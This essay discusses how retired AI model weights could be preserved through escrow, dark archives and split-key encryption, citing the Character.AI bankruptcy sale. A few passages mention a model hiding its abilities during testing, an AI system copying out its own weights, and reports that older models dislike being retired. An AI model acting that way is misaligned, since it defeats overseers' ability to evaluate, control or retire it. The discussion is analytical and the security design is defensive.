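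Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, exempts extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, from the promise to preserve them. It also says that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist.

Much of the five-point checklist for succession plans remains open. Anthropic does not appear to have published any succession arrangements, though it may have private ones.

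| Checklist item | What Anthropic has made public |
|---|---|
| A signed successor | No named successor, only the intention to look for a way |
| A tested transfer | No trial by another organisation; Opus 3 still runs, but Anthropic itself provides it |
| Money set aside | No reserve for custody after the company closes |
| Rights to transfer | No licence for another body to keep or run the weights |
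| An independent trigger | No outside body that can confirm a failure and act on it |

Outsiders also can't check that the weights exist. The promise seems to cover the first Claude models, which Anthropic retired in November 2024, a year before making it, but nobody outside the company can tell whether their weights survive. Publishing a dated list of hashes would take almost no work and would at least commit the company to particular files.

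OpenAI has been less formal. When it retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the weights on a "special hard drive" for future historians, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. He probably did not mean this as a storage plan. A single drive with a 2% yearly failure rate would have a 45% chance of failing within thirty years.

In February 2026 OpenAI removed another popular model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT but kept it available to developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights of retired models. OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

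### The sale of Character.AI

A promise that lasts for a company's lifetime is weakest when the company fails. Character.AI, which runs a service where people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 12 October 2026. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims and interests, as far as bankruptcy law allows.

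Character.AI reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expects to complete them around 31 December, 80 days after it filed for bankruptcy.

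The new owner of a model may be hard to identify in advance. Smirks and Pangs was created on 13 November, one day before Character.AI named it as the opening bidder for the platform. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The company named the investment firm Octave Advisors only after the judge made disclosure a condition.

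The standard contract for bidders transferred the assets "as is". Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that it also had none of the nine conditions that state attorneys general wanted for users' data. Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale. A promise to preserve old models would probably have to as well. The buyer plans to keep the service running, so it has a commercial reason to keep the current models, but may have none to keep retired ones.

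An archive that already had a copy and a licence would be much safer. Disney's bid shows that one party can hold permanent rights to use a company's technology while another buys the business. A developer could give an archive a similar licence, limited to preservation. The developer should grant it while its own finances are sound, because courts can sometimes undo gifts a company made shortly before it failed.

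The case also shows that the law can require models to be destroyed. On 20 November the attorneys general asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, explains that they cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required companies to destroy models. One, a 2022 order against WW International and its children's programme Kurbo, covered any model built from personal information that the programme had collected from children under 13. Another covered models that the photo app Everalbum had built from biometric data.

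Jones argues that deleting the children's chats would not be enough, because a model can retain personal information from its training data. If he is right, a custodian may have to destroy the model to comply with a deletion order. The custody agreement should therefore specify in advance which courts' orders the custodian will obey.

### Four possible custodians

The developer could remain the only custodian of the weights, as it usually is now. It could also deposit a copy with a commercial escrow agent under a contract that names a beneficiary, usually a business customer that depends on the software. The agent releases the copy to the beneficiary if, for example, the developer stops supporting the product.

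A dark archive would work more like Portico or CLOCKSS. A non-profit would hold the weights for a public purpose and open them only after a trigger event. In the fourth arrangement, several institutions would store encrypted copies that none of them could decrypt alone.

| | Developer alone | Commercial escrow | Dark archive | Several institutions with encrypted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the developer closes | The weights go to a buyer or disappear | The named customer may get them, if the escrow is still in force | The archive keeps them under its own licence | The copies survive, and enough holders together can open them |
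| Theft risk | No extra copies, but the developer's own systems remain a target | One more organisation to attack | One more organisation, with staff who may be able to read the weights | More places to steal a file from, but the file is useless without the key |
| Cost | Storage only | The agent's fees, plus any tests | Permanent staff, secure storage and insurance | Similar, plus the work of coordinating the holders |
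| What outsiders can verify | Very little | What the agent agrees to test and report | Whatever the auditors may inspect | Regular comparisons between holders, and supervised tests |

Escrow is the easiest arrangement to set up because companies already sell it, but it suits a customer with a business to protect. A future historian or court would not be a party to the contract or pay the fees. The escrow agent is also a company that could close or be sold.

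Staff would account for most of a dark archive's budget. Employing three people at $100,000 a year each would require an endowment of about $10 million, assuming the archive could safely spend 3% of it a year. The same staff could look after many models, so developers could share the cost.

The best arrangement for a model worth keeping for decades probably combines the last two. One non-profit would manage the contracts, tests and money, and independent institutions in several countries would store the encrypted copies. The developer could also keep a copy.

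### Why more copies are not always better

Each new holder of model weights makes permanent loss less likely but theft more likely. For the river heights, another independent copy has almost no downside, because a stolen table would reveal only how high the river was. Someone who stole model weights could run the model without the developer's filters, retrain it to remove its refusals and pass it on, and nobody could get it back.

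Haggstrom uses this danger to argue in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should not have made its promise. He notes that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release, and that a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. If a developer learned after release that a model was extremely good at designing biological weapons, the developer would have to shut it down quickly. If the developer kept the weights, an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. Haggstrom thinks keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless if the danger were severe enough.

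A reader replied that the developer could keep such a model offline in a high-security facility, study what had gone wrong, and delete it on a fixed date. That would suit investigators, who would badly want to examine a model that had caused a disaster. Anthropic's later exception for extreme cases also partly addresses the objection, although its only example is a legal requirement.

Haggstrom's argument is strong for a model with a proven and severe danger. It is much weaker for most retired models, because a thief could do as much harm with a newer model that anyone can download. A custody agreement could therefore start with one or two holders for a recent model and add others when outside experts agree that stealing it would give an attacker little advantage. A model's age alone is not enough reason to add holders, since people may find new ways to use an old model.

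### Splitting the key

Encryption lets a repository add copies with less risk of theft. The custodian scrambles the weights with a secret number, called a key, and gives every holder the complete encrypted file. It then splits the key into five shares so that any three holders can rebuild it but two can't.

A common way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is 42. (A real one might have 78 digits.) The custodian picks two random numbers, say 15 and 7, and calculates the share for holder number x as the remainder after dividing this sum by 97:

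42 + 15x + 7x²

The shares for holders 1 to 5 are 64, 3, 53, 20 and 1. The custodian then destroys the key and the two random numbers. If holders 1, 2 and 3 later agree to open the file, they calculate:

3 × 64 − 3 × 3 + 53 = 236

Dividing 236 by 97 leaves a remainder of 42, which is the key. Any other three holders can recover the key the same way, using different multipliers. Two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key, because every possible key from 0 to 96 fits those two shares equally well.

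Requiring more shares for recovery makes theft less likely but loss more likely. In the table below, each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share in a decade and a separate 5% chance of leaking it, and the holders fail independently.

| Shares needed to open the file | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that the key leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3 in ten million | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
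| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 3 in ten million |

The 5% figures are illustrative and would be far too low if three holders used the same security contractor. But the table shows why three of five is a sensible starting point, and why a custodian might choose four of five for a more dangerous model.

Holders can also issue new shares of the same key without reassembling the key. If they delete the old shares, any that a thief has stolen become useless, unless the thief has enough to rebuild the key. Yearly renewal would reduce both chances in the three-of-five row by a factor of nearly 90, because three holders would have to fail in the same year.

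Encrypting the weights means that the key must be preserved too. If three holders lose their shares, nobody can decrypt the file, even with five perfect copies. The LOCKSS designers avoided long-lived keys for this reason. A library could do without them because the journals were not dangerous, but a custodian of closed weights probably can't.

Ciphers, like hash functions, weaken over time. Holders can protect a file by adding a second layer of encryption without decrypting the first, though they must then look after another key. The new layer doesn't protect copies that have already been stolen. A thief who took the encrypted file in 2030 could wait until 2060 for a way to break it. The model may be harmless by then, but the custodian should not count on that if the model can provide detailed information about weapons.

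### What outsiders can check without reading the weights

A developer could deposit the wrong file by mistake, or a useless one on purpose, and encryption would hide the error for decades. The following procedure would reduce that risk:

1. Before retiring the model, the developer publishes the hash of its weights. The hash does not reveal the weights.
2. In an offline room, staff from two other institutions check the hash and run the acceptance test on the model. They compare its answers with those of the public service, which is still running.
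3. They encrypt the weights, record the hash of the encrypted file, split the key and send the holders their copies and shares.
4. The holders regularly compare their encrypted files with LOCKSS-style polls or random-number challenges. They do not need the key for this.
5. Each holder checks its share against public values, which some versions of secret sharing provide.
6. Every few years, three holders open one copy in the offline room and repeat the acceptance test. Staff then encrypt it again with a new key.

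The fourth step gives outsiders good evidence that the files are intact, and the second gives them some evidence that the files contain the right model. The sixth is the only full test of recovery, but it briefly puts the whole key and the readable weights in one place. A custodian could run this step often for an old, weak model and rarely for a dangerous one. Tests on the old model would still show whether the holders can find their key shares, follow the instructions and get the software to work.

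The holders' encrypted files can match only if they all use the same key, so losing that key would make every copy unreadable. A second set of copies encrypted with a different key would protect against that loss, but would also give a thief a second key to target.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests a more distant possibility, an AI inspector that would have full access to private hardware, report only whether it had found a violation, and then discard its memories of the inspection. All parties could examine its source code beforehand. Such an inspector could confirm that a vault held a working model without showing anyone the weights. The parties would still have to make sure that the inspector running in the vault was the one they had examined.

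### Conditions for opening, copying and deleting a model

When CLOCKSS opens a journal, anyone can read and copy it. Most legitimate users of a model need only its outputs, so an agreement about weights should treat keeping the model, running it and giving out copies as separate decisions. The conditions below are a starting point for a lawyer to redraft.

| Condition | Who decides | What happens |
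|---|---|---|
| The developer misses two monthly reports and ignores a notice for 30 days | The archive, with the agreement of one other holder | The custodians take over storage and testing; the model stays closed |
| The company or the model changes owner | The archive | The new owner has 60 days to sign the agreement; the custodians keep their copies either way |
| A court needs evidence | The court | Staff run the model offline and supply the answers |
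| A researcher applies for access | Three of five panel members | The researcher runs approved experiments in the archive's facility but gets no copy |
| The model has been retired for 25 years, and outside evaluators find that release would add little danger | Four of five panel members, after 90 days' public notice | The archive publishes the weights |
| A final court order requires deletion, or evaluators find a severe danger that storage can't contain | The court, or otherwise four of five panel members | The holders destroy their shares and files |

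The panel could consist of an archivist, a security specialist, an AI researcher, a lawyer and someone to represent the model's possible interests. The developer should be able to present its case but should not have a veto, since a successor company might want to hide embarrassing evidence. The holders would use their shares only after checking that the panel had followed the rules, so an intruder or a government that gained control of the panel would still need shares from three of the five institutions.

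The table uses missed reports rather than bankruptcy as the sign of failure because US law limits clauses that take away a company's rights solely for filing for bankruptcy. A company in bankruptcy may also keep operating for months, as Character.AI has.

Split keys also make deletion easier. If three of the five holders destroy their shares, nobody can open any copy, even one on a forgotten disk. But a holder could have secretly copied its share, and no test can rule that out. A regulator that ordered a deletion would have to rely on sworn statements and inspections, as it does when a company deletes its own model.

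### Whom the custody serves

The designated community affects what the custodian must keep and how often it must run the model. Courts may need the model only once, but they need the exact version, proof of who has held it, and logs of what the original system did. Researchers need to run many experiments, and some will want to study the calculations inside the model, which they can't do by sending it prompts.

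Former users are the most expensive group to serve because they want to use the model every day. A stored copy doesn't allow that unless someone also pays for the GPUs to run it. When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, public outcry led it to bring the model back. Haggstrom considers users' attachment to the model misguided.

The model itself could also be a beneficiary, if it has interests. Bostrom and Shulman propose storing the most advanced current AI systems so that people could later revive them and improve their existence. They argue that society may have to restrict early AI systems for safety and may owe them compensation. If copies survive, people can restrict the systems now and compensate them when it is safe. They present these ideas as tentative.

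They would ideally save the full state of every running copy of a system when that copy ends. If that is impractical, they would save enough to reconstruct the state exactly, such as the model, its random numbers and everything users typed. As a last resort, they would save whatever allows a close imitation. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the cost of running the system might be reasonable.

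If a developer spent $1 billion running a model, 0.1% of that would be $1 million, and storing the weights alone would cost far less. Saving the conversations would also be affordable, since a billion of them at 400 kilobytes each come to 400 terabytes, or about $100,000 a year per copy at Amazon's standard price. Privacy is a greater obstacle than cost, so a custodian could reasonably keep the weights of every model and save conversations only from users who agree.

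One doubt about the proposal is that nobody knows whether current models have interests. A participant in *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, an online discussion of the paper, argues that the idea of later benefits rests on confusing what training selected for with what the system values. By analogy, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but few people would accept extra descendants as compensation. Future custodians might therefore revive a model without knowing what would benefit it. Anthropic tries to record a model's preferences by interviewing it while it is still in use.

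The interviews are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, describes evidence that many models, especially older Claude models, strongly dislike being retired. Anthropic acknowledges that an interview's setting can bias a model's answers, and this is also true of its critics' interviews. If the older models do object to no longer running, storing their weights alone would not satisfy them.

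If a model has interests, storing its weights could even harm it, because anyone who obtained them could run the model however they liked. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind could amount to kidnapping. Securing the weights would therefore protect such a model as well as the public.

Courts and researchers are the best choice for the main designated community. An auditor can test whether the custodian meets their needs, and a package complete enough for them would also let someone revive the model later for its own sake. The agreement can name the model as a possible beneficiary without settling whether it has interests.

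### Adapting the audit requirements

CCSDS intends ISO 16363 for every kind of digital repository, so a vault for weights could in principle apply for certification. CoreTrustSeal excludes services that only store files. The table shows how the main requirements of both schemes would apply to such a vault.

| Fit | Requirement | What it would mean for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Succession and money (ISO 3.1.2 and 3.4; CoreTrustSeal R03 and R05) | A signed successor and a protected reserve |
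| Unchanged | Finding and repairing damage (ISO 5.1.1.3; R14) | The holders compare encrypted files |
| Unchanged | Provenance (R07) | Signed hashes, version names and a record of every opening |
| Needs rewriting | Designated community and reuse (ISO 3.3.1; R13) | Courts and researchers can run the model and pass the acceptance test, usually without receiving a copy |
| Needs rewriting | Contracts and rights (ISO 3.5; R02) | The licence survives a sale, and the contract covers orders to delete |
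| Needs rewriting | Security (ISO 5.2; R16) | Nobody can copy the weights or rebuild the key alone |
| Needs rewriting | Discovery (R12) | A public catalogue entry with a permanent identifier, but no download |
| Does not fit | Active preservation by every holder (CoreTrustSeal's scope rule) | An institution with only an encrypted file can't tell whether the model still works |
| Does not fit | A fully public self-assessment | Some details of sites, staff and key shares have to stay secret |

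The access rules could build on the access policy in ISO 16363, which CCSDS defines as a document, authorised by the repository's management, that can give different rights to system administrators, the designated community and general users. A custodian of weights would also distinguish between storing, running and copying the model. For example, an administrator might be allowed to replace a disk but not run the model, while a researcher might be allowed to run the model but not copy it.

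The scope rule is less of a problem if the non-profit managing the arrangement applies for certification, makes the preservation decisions and uses the other holders only for storage. The non-profit would have to show reviewers that its designated community has real access, so a vault that refused every request would probably fail certification.

Secrecy also limits what an auditor can see, and too much would prevent an ISO audit. The parties should therefore agree before the first deposit that auditors may watch the acceptance test, choose which encrypted files to challenge, and inspect the logs, but may not take away the weights or see a complete key. The public version of the report could omit the key holders' names and locations but give the date and result of every test.
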